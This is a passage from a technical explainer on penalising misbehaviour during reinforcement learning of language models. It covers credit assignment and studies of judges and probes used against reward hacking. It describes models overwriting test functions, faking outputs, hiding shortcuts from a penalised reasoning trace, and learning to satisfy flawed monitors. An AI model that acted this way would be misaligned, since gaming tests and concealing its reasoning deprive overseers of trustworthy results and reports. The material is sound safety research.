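With *R* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the pessimistic lower and upper limits for *P* are about 1.16 and 2.0, so a penalty of 1.5 leaves some margin on both sides. If the lower limit exceeded the upper one, the designer would need a better judge, a reward for harmless effort, or a different approach, such as discarding flagged episodes.

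The designer should repeat the calculation for each kind of misbehaviour. If the judge catches 90% of cases overall but only 20% of one kind, that kind needs a penalty of at least 4.5 even without false flags. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that rewards wrongly given to buggy code were concentrated on certain tasks, and warned that averages are too coarse for checking a reward.

Short training runs with several penalty sizes around the calculated one can then test the choice. People should label some of the resulting episodes and count misbehaviour, successes and idle episodes separately, since the number of flags could fall for several reasons.

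The designer can't predict everything the agent will learn from the first sample alone. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct reasoning but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write fake Python output with made-up numbers, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. This collapse could happen even when the checker rarely accepted wrong answers at the start. The designer should therefore stop the run if fresh labels show that the catch rate has fallen to the false-flag rate, because no penalty size can help after that.

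## How a penalty reaches the behaviour that earned it

Even a penalty of the right size can discourage the wrong actions. A judge that reads whole episodes scores each one at the end, perhaps long after the harm, so the training algorithm has to identify which action to make less likely.

### One harmful step out of five

Suppose an episode has five steps. The agent does harm at step 3, and the judge's penalty of 1 arrives after step 5. There are no other rewards, and γ is 1. Without a critic, the algorithm credits each action with the return that followed it. That return is −1 for all five actions, so training discourages all five, although only the one at step 3 was harmful.

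A critic can narrow this down. Suppose the agent does harm in 60% of its episodes, always at step 3. A well-trained critic then predicts a return of −0.6 until step 3. Once the agent has done the harm, the penalty is certain and the prediction drops to −1. The algorithm can estimate the advantage of each action from the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step *t*. Steps 1 and 2 leave the prediction at −0.6, so they get 0. Step 3 lowers it from −0.6 to −1 and gets −0.4. Step 4 leaves it at −1 and gets 0. At step 5 the penalty arrives as predicted, so that step gets −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0. Only step 3, the harmful action, gets a negative number.

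If the agent avoids the harm at step 3, the prediction rises from −0.6 to 0 and the action gets +0.6. Once the agent has improved and does harm in only 10% of episodes, a harmful action gets −0.9 and an action that avoids harm gets +0.1.

Earlier actions can be partly to blame too. If step 2 takes the robot right up to the cat and raises the chance of harm from 0.3 to 0.6, step 2 gets a reward of −0.3, even in episodes where the cat survives.

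This works only if the state shows that the agent has done harm. Suppose the state after step 3 looks the same whether or not the agent did harm. The critic then keeps predicting −0.6 until the penalty arrives, so step 3 gets nothing and step 5 gets −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, whatever the agent did there. An algorithm that used only these one-step changes would never learn to avoid the harm.

Whittingham's reward model received the whole sequence of grids, but the critic received only the current ones. If the cat disappears from its grid when it dies, the critic can predict the penalty. If the cat's tile stayed marked, the critic couldn't distinguish a dead cat from a live one that the robot had driven past. A designer can fix this by adding a marker for harm to the state, which needs to be given only to the critic. A language model's state contains everything it has written so far, so the harmful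 action is usually somewhere in the text, but the critic still has to recognise it as something the judge will penalise.

### Spreading the blame backwards

*Generalised advantage estimation*, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2016, protects against a critic that misses the harm. It gives each action its own δ plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

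λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ that mixed two rewards in the cheese maze. When λ is 0, the advantage is just the action's own δ, and when λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the actual return minus the critic's prediction at that step. The PPO software that Whittingham used sets λ to 0.95 by default.

The table shows the advantages in the five-step episode when the agent does harm at step 3.

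| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harm visible, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm visible, λ = 0.95 | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm hidden, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Harm hidden, λ = 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.40 |

When λ is 0.95 and the critic can detect the harm, the two innocent steps before the harmful one get almost as much blame as it does. When the agent avoids the harm, the same two steps get +0.54 and +0.57. Over many episodes the praise and blame for them cancel out, which adds noise without pushing the policy in any direction. The benefit of this λ is that some blame reaches step 3 even when the critic can't detect the harm.

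That protection weakens the further the harm is from the end of the episode. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, the weight on the final TD error is multiplied by about 0.94 for each step back. The action behind a hidden harm 50 steps before the end receives less than 5% of that error, so long episodes need either a higher λ or a critic whose inputs include what happened.

### Blame without a critic

GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic. Suppose a language model writes four answers to a programming problem. One is correct, one is an honest attempt that fails, and two are hacks that trick the tests. The judge flags one of the hacks and misses the other. Every answer except the honest failure gets a task reward of 1 from the tests.

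| Answer | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Flagged hack | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.51 |
| Missed hack | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.90 |

When the penalty equals the task reward, a flagged hack gets the same reward as an honest failure. Training discourages both equally, so it doesn't teach a model that can't solve the problem to fail honestly. It may even favour hacking, since some hacks are missed and keep their reward. Cancelling the reward of flagged answers, as Whittingham did with flagged episodes, has the same effect here. A penalty of 2 puts the flagged hack below the honest failure, but it also narrows the gap in advantage between the correct answer and the honest failure from 2 to about 1.2. The missed hack gets the same advantage as the correct answer whatever the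 size of the penalty.

The flagged hack may contain 50 sensible lines and one that tampers with the tests, but every token in all 51 lines gets the same penalty of −1.51. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that other common methods without a critic also give every token in a response the same value.

Comparing many attempts can still isolate the bad behaviour. If the agent in the five-step episode makes 100 attempts and 60 do harm, the mean return is −0.6. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every step of a harmful attempt gets −0.4 and every step of a harmless one gets +0.6. If all 100 attempts begin with the same step, that step gets a total of 60 × (−0.4) + 40 × 0.6 = 0. The harmful action occurs only in the 60 harmful attempts, so its total is 60 × (−0.4) = −24. A critic that can detect the harm assigns the same −0.4 and +0.6, but only to step 3.

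With few attempts or long answers, the cancellation is rough, and the policy changes partly at random. GRPO also makes a mistake that more attempts won't correct. Suppose the robot beeps after step 3 in 50 of the 60 harmful attempts and in 10 of the 40 harmless ones. Beeping gets 50 × (−0.4) + 10 × 0.6 = −14, or about −0.23 per beep, although it hurts nobody. A critic whose input included the harm would give those beeps 0, because the penalty was already certain. GRPO discourages anything that usually accompanies the harm. It stops discouraging beeping once the agent no longer does harm, but by then the robot may have stopped beeping.

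GiGPO, a method from 2025, makes the comparison more precise by also comparing actions taken from the same state (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If ten attempts reach the same tile beside the cat, GiGPO compares what each earned from that tile onwards. The attempts that rolled over the cat do worse than those that went around it, and earlier differences between the attempts don't affect this comparison. GiGPO adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole episode.

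GiGPO's extra term helps only when states recur exactly. This happens often in a grid world or a simple web shop, but two long essays rarely share a state after the first few words. If no state recurs, the term is zero and GiGPO gives each episode a single advantage, as GRPO does.

### When the judge points to the fault

A judge can do part of this work by identifying the step at fault. Suppose it attaches the penalty of 1 directly to step 3. The critic predicts −0.6 before that step and 0 afterwards, because the agent has already received the penalty. Step 3 gets −1 + 0 − (−0.6) = −0.4, the same as before, but the harm no longer has to be visible in the state.

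The judge doesn't have to put the penalty on exactly the right step, but putting it too early is worse than putting it too late. Suppose the cat dies at step 3 and the judge penalises step 4, when the robot rolls away from the bloodstain. A critic whose input shows the dead cat will learn to predict this penalty as soon as step 3 is over, which lowers the advantage of step 3. If the judge penalises step 2 instead, the penalty doesn't count against step 3, because an action's advantage includes only the rewards that come with it or after it. If the timing of the harm is unclear, the judge should therefore penalise the last plausible step.

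In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) had a judging model mark passages in a language model's writing. They call the judge a critic, although it does not predict future reward. In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to write more positive continuations of text openings. A small classifier scored each finished text, and GPT-2 received that score as its reward at the last token. GPT-3.5 then marked the positive and negative passages, and each token received an extra reward of 0.2 in a positive passage or −0.2 in a negative one.

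GPT-2 trained with PPO on the classifier's score alone gave negative openings a positive continuation 43% of the time. Adding the marked passages raised this to 59%, according to a different classifier. In a second experiment, on toxic language, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 4.4% to 0.7%. That test is less independent because the tool that measured toxicity also supplied the training reward.

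Cao and colleagues then checked whether it mattered which tokens received the extra rewards. In the toxicity experiment, they kept the share of rewarded tokens about the same but picked the tokens at random, and the improvement vanished. They conclude that the gain came mainly from accurate credit assignment.

The experiment clearly shows that GPT-3.5's feedback mattered, but not that marking the toxic passages helped more than a single overall score would have. Random placement removed the information about where the toxic passages were, but it also removed most of the information about which texts contained them, because a clean text now received about as many extra rewards as a toxic one of the same length. Separating the two effects would require keeping each text's total extra reward the same and changing only how it was distributed within the text.

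A judge can also concentrate reward on important moments without being asked to find them. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of which of two moments from an agent's episodes showed more progress. In a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the reward model's output stood out when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. The agent no longer had to connect a reward at the goal with a key it had picked up much earlier, and it learned the task in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

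Klissarov and colleagues also compared the reward model with the critics of agents at different stages of training. Its outputs were closer to those of critics from well-trained agents than to those of critics from agents early in training. This may explain the faster learning, because an agent's critic is usually poor early in training, and the reward model supplied something like the predictions of a much better one.

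Both experiments involve more reward than punishment. A judge that can recognise the key as progress can probably recognise a crushed cat as a setback, but only if it is shown that moment. Klissarov and colleagues sampled moments at random from throughout the episodes. A judge that compared only final states would have given much less feedback about the key.

### Splitting one verdict among many steps

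Some newer methods keep a single reward for the whole episode and work out afterwards how to divide it. In the method that Qu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Latent Reward*, describe, GPT-4o writes a program that turns each state and action into a few relevant measurements. A small network converts these into a reward for the step, and training adjusts it so that the step rewards add up to the reward for the episode:

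$$\min\ \Big(R - \sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2$$

Suppose *R* is −1 whenever the cat dies and 0 otherwise, and one measurement shows whether the robot and the cat are on the same tile. The network can fit every episode by giving −1 to the step where they meet and 0 to every other step. If the program omits that measurement, the network has to fit the penalty using something else, such as the number of steps near the cat.

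Qu and colleagues tested this with ordinary task rewards on simulated robots. It worked better than earlier ways of dividing a reward, and on some tasks the agents outperformed those trained on the true reward for every step. It is less clear whether it works as well with a judge's verdicts, since a wrong verdict on a whole episode would force the network to assign a penalty to some step.

Zhang and colleagues instead look inside the judge. They ask a language model whether an answer meets a criterion, such as giving sound medical advice, and the judge replies "True" or "False". They then calculate how sensitive that reply is to each token of the answer. If *z* is the judge's reply and $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token *t* inside the judge, the token's score is

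$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t}\log p(z)$$

This roughly estimates how much the token contributed to the judge's confidence in its verdict. A softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the reward for the criterion. If a criterion describes a fault, it can carry a negative weight, and the tokens then share a penalty. The method takes one extra calculation per verdict, but it needs access to the judge's internals, which companies don't offer for models such as GPT-5.

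Zhang and colleagues credit each token with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, so a token's share of the penalty differs from the blame it receives. Suppose a penalty of 1 falls on an answer of five tokens, and the third, which is at fault, gets 80% of it while the others get 5% each. The returns are then −1, −0.95, −0.9, −0.1 and −0.05. The tokens after the fault get little blame, but the two before it get slightly more than the faulty token itself. Clearing those two still requires comparison with other answers.

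For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the score on a set of medical questions to 44.5, compared with 39.5 for ordinary GRPO. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, so the improvement did not come from a more capable judge. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used only the size of each token's gradient, not its direction. They write that even this cruder version consistently beat GRPO, but the GRPO scores they list there are those of the untrained model. Against the scores of the GRPO-trained model, the cruder version did better on two sets of questions and worse on the other two. Giving tokens separate rewards evidently isn't enough if the reward is divided poorly among them.

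### Facts from the judge, scores from a formula

Chen and colleagues calculate the agent's score with a formula, using facts the judge supplies about each step. The judge reads a finished episode once and lists which of the task's requirements each step met, broke or repaired. Suppose an agent has to buy a lotion of a certain size and scent, below a certain price. The size and scent requirements depend on the product being right, but the price requirement does not. The agent's score is the average over these four requirements. A requirement counts as 0 if the agent hasn't met it, about 0.37 if the agent has met it but has broken the one it directly depends on, and 1 otherwise.

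Each step's reward is the change in this score. If the agent has met all four requirements and then swaps the lotion for a body wash, its score falls from 1 to (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4 = 0.43. The swap gets a penalty of 0.57, and the sensible steps before it keep their rewards. Going back to the lotion earns 0.57. As with potential-based shaping, the agent gains no net reward by leaving a state and returning to it, at least without discounting.

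In most of their runs, however, Chen and colleagues capped the rewards and penalties for single steps at 0.3. The penalty for the swap is then only 0.3. If the agent undoes the mistake in one step and confirms the right product in the next, it can earn 0.3 and then another 0.25. The mistake would then leave it with 0.25 more reward, much like the bicycle that earned reward by going round in circles. Chen and colleagues accept that capping can stop rewards and penalties from cancelling out, and they don't claim that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

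A small model trained on a household text game with these step rewards added to GiGPO succeeded in 96.9% of unfamiliar games, compared with 86.9% for GiGPO alone with the same training budget. A larger model already succeeded in 98.1% with GiGPO alone and gained only half a percentage point with the step rewards. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

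Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison that Cao and colleagues had left out. On mathematics problems, they used the same judge's lists either as step rewards or collapsed into a single score per answer, which still showed which answers were better. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 58.2% with step rewards and 56.9% with the single score. A model with 4 billion averaged 79.5% and 79.1%, a difference too small to show which method was better. So knowing which steps deserved credit helped a little in these experiments. This mostly meant locating good steps, because only 3.5% of the steps that received any credit in the smaller model's answers, and 1.2% in the larger model's, received negative credit. The experiments therefore left the value of locating faults largely untested.

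Misplaced penalties did more damage. When Chen and colleagues arranged the shopping task's requirements into a single chain, so that one mistake also reduced the credit for unrelated requirements further along, success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. A simpler rule that gave credit only up to the first error helped in the household game, where the subtasks do form a chain, but hurt performance in the shopping task.

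Step rewards can also keep the agent from finishing its task. When the model had to search for information before answering a question, rewarding only progress eventually taught it to keep searching and never answer. The method beat GiGPO only after Chen and colleagues added rewards for committing to an answer.

The judge added a modest amount of training time, since it read each episode only once and in the household game read only the failures. A training step took 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 for GiGPO. The judge assigned credit somewhat differently when it read the same episodes twice, and the two sets of step rewards had a correlation of 0.86.

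### Two agents, one penalty

The same problem arises when several agents share a reward. If two household robots work together and one kills the cat, a shared penalty also discourages whatever the other was doing at the time.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, had a language model assess each move separately from each agent's point of view. If one agent helps and the other gets in the way, the combined result is hard to rank, but the model can rank the move as progress for the first agent and a setback for the second. Each agent then gets its own reward. They also prompted the model to assume that the teammate will do the best thing next, so that a hesitant teammate does not affect the assessment. Agents trained this way learned faster than agents with handwritten individual rewards. A language model could assign penalties in the same way, provided it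 can tell which agent did the damage.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Hacking-related words became 61% rarer, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run did not contribute to any released model.

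In the passage that Cheng quotes, signs of hacking grew by 26%. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

Suppose a shortcut earns a task reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, and a shortcut that the model mentions in its reasoning gets a penalty of 2. Mentioned shortcuts then earn −1, honest attempts 0.5 and silent shortcuts 1, so the model earns the most by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Raising the penalty to 20 would not help, because silent shortcuts would still earn 1.

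Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. If the judge is shown only the model's actions and final answer, mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning doesn't change the chance of being flagged, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

Under GRPO, the penalty still reaches the reasoning, because every token of a flagged answer gets the same negative advantage. Frank remarks about a shortcut occur mostly in answers that take one, so training may discourage them for the same reason it discouraged the robot's beeps. Calculating the advantage of the reasoning tokens from the task reward alone would prevent this, but in the group of four programming answers, it would give the reasoning behind the flagged hack an advantage of +0.58. Training would then encourage the model to plan hacks while discouraging the code that carries them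 out. Giving the reasoning in flagged answers an advantage of zero avoids both problems, although the penalty can then change the model's plans only indirectly, through the answer's other tokens.

Google's comparison run suggests that such measures may not always be necessary, since talk of hacking stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was hidden.

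## What happens when the judge is often wrong

Assigning a penalty to the right step doesn't help if the verdict was wrong. Wong and colleagues measured the harm a judge's mistakes do when a language model learns to cheat at programming. Their first benchmark, published in December 2025, used three runs per setting. A larger one, published in November 2026, used ten and overturned some of the first benchmark's conclusions.

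### A model that replaces its own tests

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 992 programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and the model wrote no reasoning before its answers. An answer received a reward of 3 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code.

The prompt named the function that would run the tests. If an answer defined its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real one, and the answer could pass without solving the problem. The prompt didn't point out this loophole, and before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to test problems passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. Another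 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

Experiments on the first benchmark compared two ways of using a flag. *Penalising* subtracted 3 from the answer's reward, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. *Discarding* left the answer out of the update.

In some runs, the flags were perfect labels obtained by running the real tests. Wong and colleagues also tested versions of these labels with some flipped at random to lower their accuracy to 90% or 70%. In other runs, the flags came from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or from a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer once. They ran each combination three times.

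### Penalising against discarding

With perfect labels, both methods worked. Hacks made up about 0% of answers after penalising and 0.9% after discarding. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained on the same problems without the loophole. This surprised Wong and colleagues, who could not explain it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less reliable. It correctly judged about 67% of a held-out set of answers before training and about 50% of answers during training. It still caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, so most of its mistakes were flagging answers that weren't hacks. Penalising the answers it flagged still kept hacks to 20% or less at the end of every run, but discarding them failed in two of three runs. Both methods left the model noticeably worse at coding than when they used the probe or perfect labels.

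The probe did better. No run that used it for penalties contained more than three hacks out of about 51,000 answers. One of the three runs that used it for discarding failed.

Across all the sources, the hacking rate ended above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. Most runs either prevented hacking completely or ended with 40% to 60% hacks, so one unlucky run could change the apparent result for a whole setting.

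Discarding did have one advantage, which appeared when Wong and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the flags. Models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3), so the true difference could be very small.

### Why discarding protects less

Penalizing the answers that the judge flags pushes the model away from hacking, whereas discarding them only keeps those hacks from being reinforced. The earlier group of four programming answers, in which the judge flags one of the two hacks, shows the difference.

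| Answer | Advantage with a penalty of 2 | Advantage with discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.30 | −1.41 |
| Flagged hack | −1.51 | none |
| Missed hack | +0.90 | +0.71 |

If the two hacks are similar, the model learns from their combined effect. With the penalty, that effect is −0.61, so hacking becomes less likely. With discarding, it is +0.71, so hacking becomes more likely even though the judge caught one of the two hacks. A better judge would slow this increase, but training would still reinforce any missed hack that earns more than its group's average.

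False flags explain the difference in coding skill. Under GRPO, a penalty on a sound program counts against every token in it, so the model learns to avoid good code. If the judge discards the program instead, the model only loses one training example.

Discarding too many answers is dangerous because the hacks the judge misses become a larger share of the batch. Suppose the judge misses 20 hacks in a batch of 256 answers, or 8%. If it discards 156 of the other answers, those 20 hacks make up 20% of what remains. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so the hacks may also be most of the successful answers left. In one failed run with the probe, discards rose above half of the batch and hacks came to dominate each update. In a failed run with Claude, nearly every remaining answer was a hack.

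### Why accuracy says so little

The three probe runs with penalties had no outbreak of hacking, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. One of the three runs with 90% accurate labels did have an outbreak, and hacks averaged 15% across those three runs. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but there are good reasons a less accurate source of flags could work better.

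Accuracy combines misses and false flags, which have different effects on the model's incentives. In this benchmark, a hack that passes its own tests earns 3.5 on average minus 3*q*, where *q* is the catch rate. If the model solves a share *s* of its honest attempts and the false-flag rate is *f*, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*f*. Hacking therefore pays better whenever

$$s < 1-(q-f)$$

This is the earlier rule for the minimum penalty, with the penalty fixed at 3. It gives the following thresholds.

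| Catch rate | False-flag rate | Hacking pays when the model solves less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | never pays |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

When hacks are rare, the judges in the last two rows are both about 50% accurate. With one, hacking earns more reward on average than honest work on every problem the model sometimes fails, while with the other, honest work earns more on the easier of those problems. The judge with a 90% catch rate creates the same incentive as labels that are 70% accurate.

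In the 90% row, the trouble comes from hard problems. Wong and colleagues calculate that when hacking began, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, compared with 0.8 for a hack. But on a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.2. Raising the penalty to 4 would fix this, since a hack would then earn −0.1 and an honest failure 0.1, but it would also punish falsely flagged code more heavily.

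Claude's false-flag rate must have been about half, so by this calculation hacking should have been the better strategy on any problem the model solved less than 60% of the time. The penalty worked better than that, probably because Claude's false flags were not random. Its accuracy on the held-out answers rose from 67% to 84% if attempts at hacking counted as hacks, so many of its mistakes were flags on answers that replaced the tests without gaining from it. Penalising those answers discourages the behaviour that leads to hacking. Wong and colleagues suspect that the probe also detected such precursors, whereas randomly flipped labels fall on harmless code as often as on suspicious code.

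### Ten runs instead of three

The November 2026 experiments used a different judge (Qwen3 235B), a different probe, ten runs per setting, and 400 steps instead of 200. The results were worse. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in hacking, whether the flags came from the judge or the probe. The models trained with the judge were only slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

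Discarding with perfect labels now failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack but kept answers that replaced the tests, whether or not they also solved the problem. Training continued to encourage the ones that did solve it, and hacking eventually spread. This supports the idea that a useful judge has to flag attempted hacks as well as successful ones.

Penalties did much worse than in the first benchmark, partly because longer training gave the model more time to find hacks that the judge missed, and partly because the judges had different weaknesses. Claude had flagged too much, while Qwen3 235B caught only 67% of the hacks in the held-out set, with a false-flag rate of 3.5%. The first probe had learned from examples of this particular hack, while the second had learned from general examples of deception and caught only 51% of the hacks in the same held-out set. The second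 probe's accuracy on that set was 76%, close to the first probe's 80% during training.

Labels with random errors did as well as or better than both of these at similar accuracy. Random errors leave no pattern for the model to learn, but a real judge repeats the same kinds of mistake, and agents can learn to satisfy the judge instead of behaving better.

Testing a judge before training does little to predict how training with it will turn out. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy as judges on the held-out set (85.2% and 85.7%) and almost the same catch rate. Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved 19.4% of problems after training, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

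Wong and colleagues recommend a high catch rate, even if it means many false positives. Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop hacking. But when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty.

They also recommend easier problems. Without a judge, hacking took over in all ten runs on the standard problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%. On a set where it could initially solve 49%, six of ten runs ended in hacking, and the hacking started about 70 steps later on average. This makes sense under GRPO, because a hack gains little advantage in a group where most answers are already correct. Training for another 400 steps hardly changed the results.

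A second task shows more clearly how poorly accuracy measures a judge's usefulness. The model answered patients' medical questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis, and it got half marks for agreeing with the patient's mistake. At one threshold, a probe caught 18% of the answers that agreed with a mistake and falsely flagged 10% of the others. At a lower threshold, it caught 75% and falsely flagged 48%. Its accuracy was nearly the same at both, 62% and 61%. Penalising flagged answers at the first threshold did not reduce the behaviour at all. Discarding them instead, with the lower threshold and easier questions, reduced it by 22.4 percentage points and lowered medical performance by only 1.2 points. Removing any of these three changes made the result worse.

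Other groups report more success with penalties. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and reduced its reward according to a learned monitor's score. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the model's passing programs cheated. In longer runs with it, none did, and 21.3% of attempts passed honestly. A penalty of the same size based on the model's own reports left 50.9% cheating, although the self-reports worked better than the monitor when the penalty was halved. These runs used only eight attempts per step, compared with 256 answers in Wong and colleagues' experiments, so the model had far fewer chances to find the monitor's weaknesses.

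*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) kept hacking near zero in three runs by including a monitor's score in the reward. Building the monitor into the training loss was less reliable. By step 720, all the monitors used that way had stopped flagging a fixed set of hacks, even in runs where the model still rarely hacked.

### Random errors and consistent errors

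The same distinction appears when the verdict is the entire reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that noise in an otherwise informative verdict mainly affected how fast a model learned. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random errors delayed learning on arithmetic but had little effect on final performance. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model could switch to another format.

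Consistently accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were close enough to the right number, the model learned to give approximate ones. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model stopped improving because all its answers earned the same reward.

Even random errors seem to do more harm when they reward bad answers than when they reject good ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors to the checker during GRPO training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With no added errors, the model's average score on six benchmarks over three seeds was 48.4. Rejecting 10% of the correct answers lowered it to 47.8, and accepting 10% of the wrong ones lowered it to 46.8. The differences are small but consistent with Wong and colleagues' advice to favour a high catch rate.

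Many language-model judges lean towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some lean towards rejection, including a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### Adding penalties as new faults appear

If training keeps exposing new mistakes in the reward, a designer could keep adding penalties for them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that automates this. The main reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, and the judge penalises bad habits that the reward model appears to encourage.

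Every five training steps, Dynalize gives a large language model 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, along with the reward model's scores and whether each answer did better or worse than its group's average. The model looks for faults in the answers that did better, since training already discourages the others, and describes each fault so that a judge can recognise it in a single answer. A fault must appear in at least two groups, and a second check rejects descriptions that overlap with existing ones. Each round adds at most one penalty, and Dynalize retires a penalty when the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

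A smaller language model then checks every training answer against all the active penalties. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n$$

where *r*RM is the reward model's score and *n* is the number of penalties that the answer triggers. Finding new faults happens in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

Baldo and colleagues tested this by training a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, the model wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from readers' preferences. The control run in each task trained on the reward model alone. Separate benchmarks measured quality, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing. The late scores given below are averages over the checkpoints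 from steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Training | Best score | Late score | Reward model's late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The reward model rated the control's answers higher in both tasks, while the benchmarks rated Dynalize's higher. In the control runs, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Some habits spread to the trained model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

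The language model that proposed the penalties also scored the benchmarks, so it could have favoured answers that obeyed its own rules. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rescore the counselling conversations, and their scores showed late gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points, at least as large as the original 0.45. However, about half of the original gain came from one of the five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases, exactly what the penalties target. Clinical accuracy improved by only 0.19 points.

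The automatic check for duplicates also seems to have missed some. At least five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for, such as why a breathing exercise works. A reply loses 0.5 for each one it triggers, so its total penalty depends partly on how many ways the proposer described the same fault.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the faults in the reward model itself, by adding about 15,000 pairs of answers illustrating them to the original 30,000 training examples. The retrained reward model was no harder to exploit. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the faults were new. One was replying with only "Night." or "Talk soon.", perhaps because the added examples had trained the reward model to score long replies too low. Training on whole conversations with a simulated patient didn't prevent the decline either. Dynalize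 scored higher than the reward model alone in both tests.

These results favour updating the penalties during training, but the experiment didn't include a fixed list of penalties for comparison, and the main counselling test had only one run per condition. Dynalize can also react only to faults that have already appeared in several answers, so it could miss a rare but serious one.

### Warning signs during training

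A designer can't tell from the reward alone whether a judge is failing, because the reward can rise either way. The following signs should prompt the designer to pause the run and look at the answers.

- The judge's accuracy falls on newly labelled answers. In the first benchmark, it fell by about 16 percentage points in runs that ended in hacking and changed little in the others. The catch rate needs separate attention, since a drop there does the most damage.
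- Answers become much longer. In one failed run with discarding, their average length grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far above the other runs. The judge was wrong about most of the longest answers.
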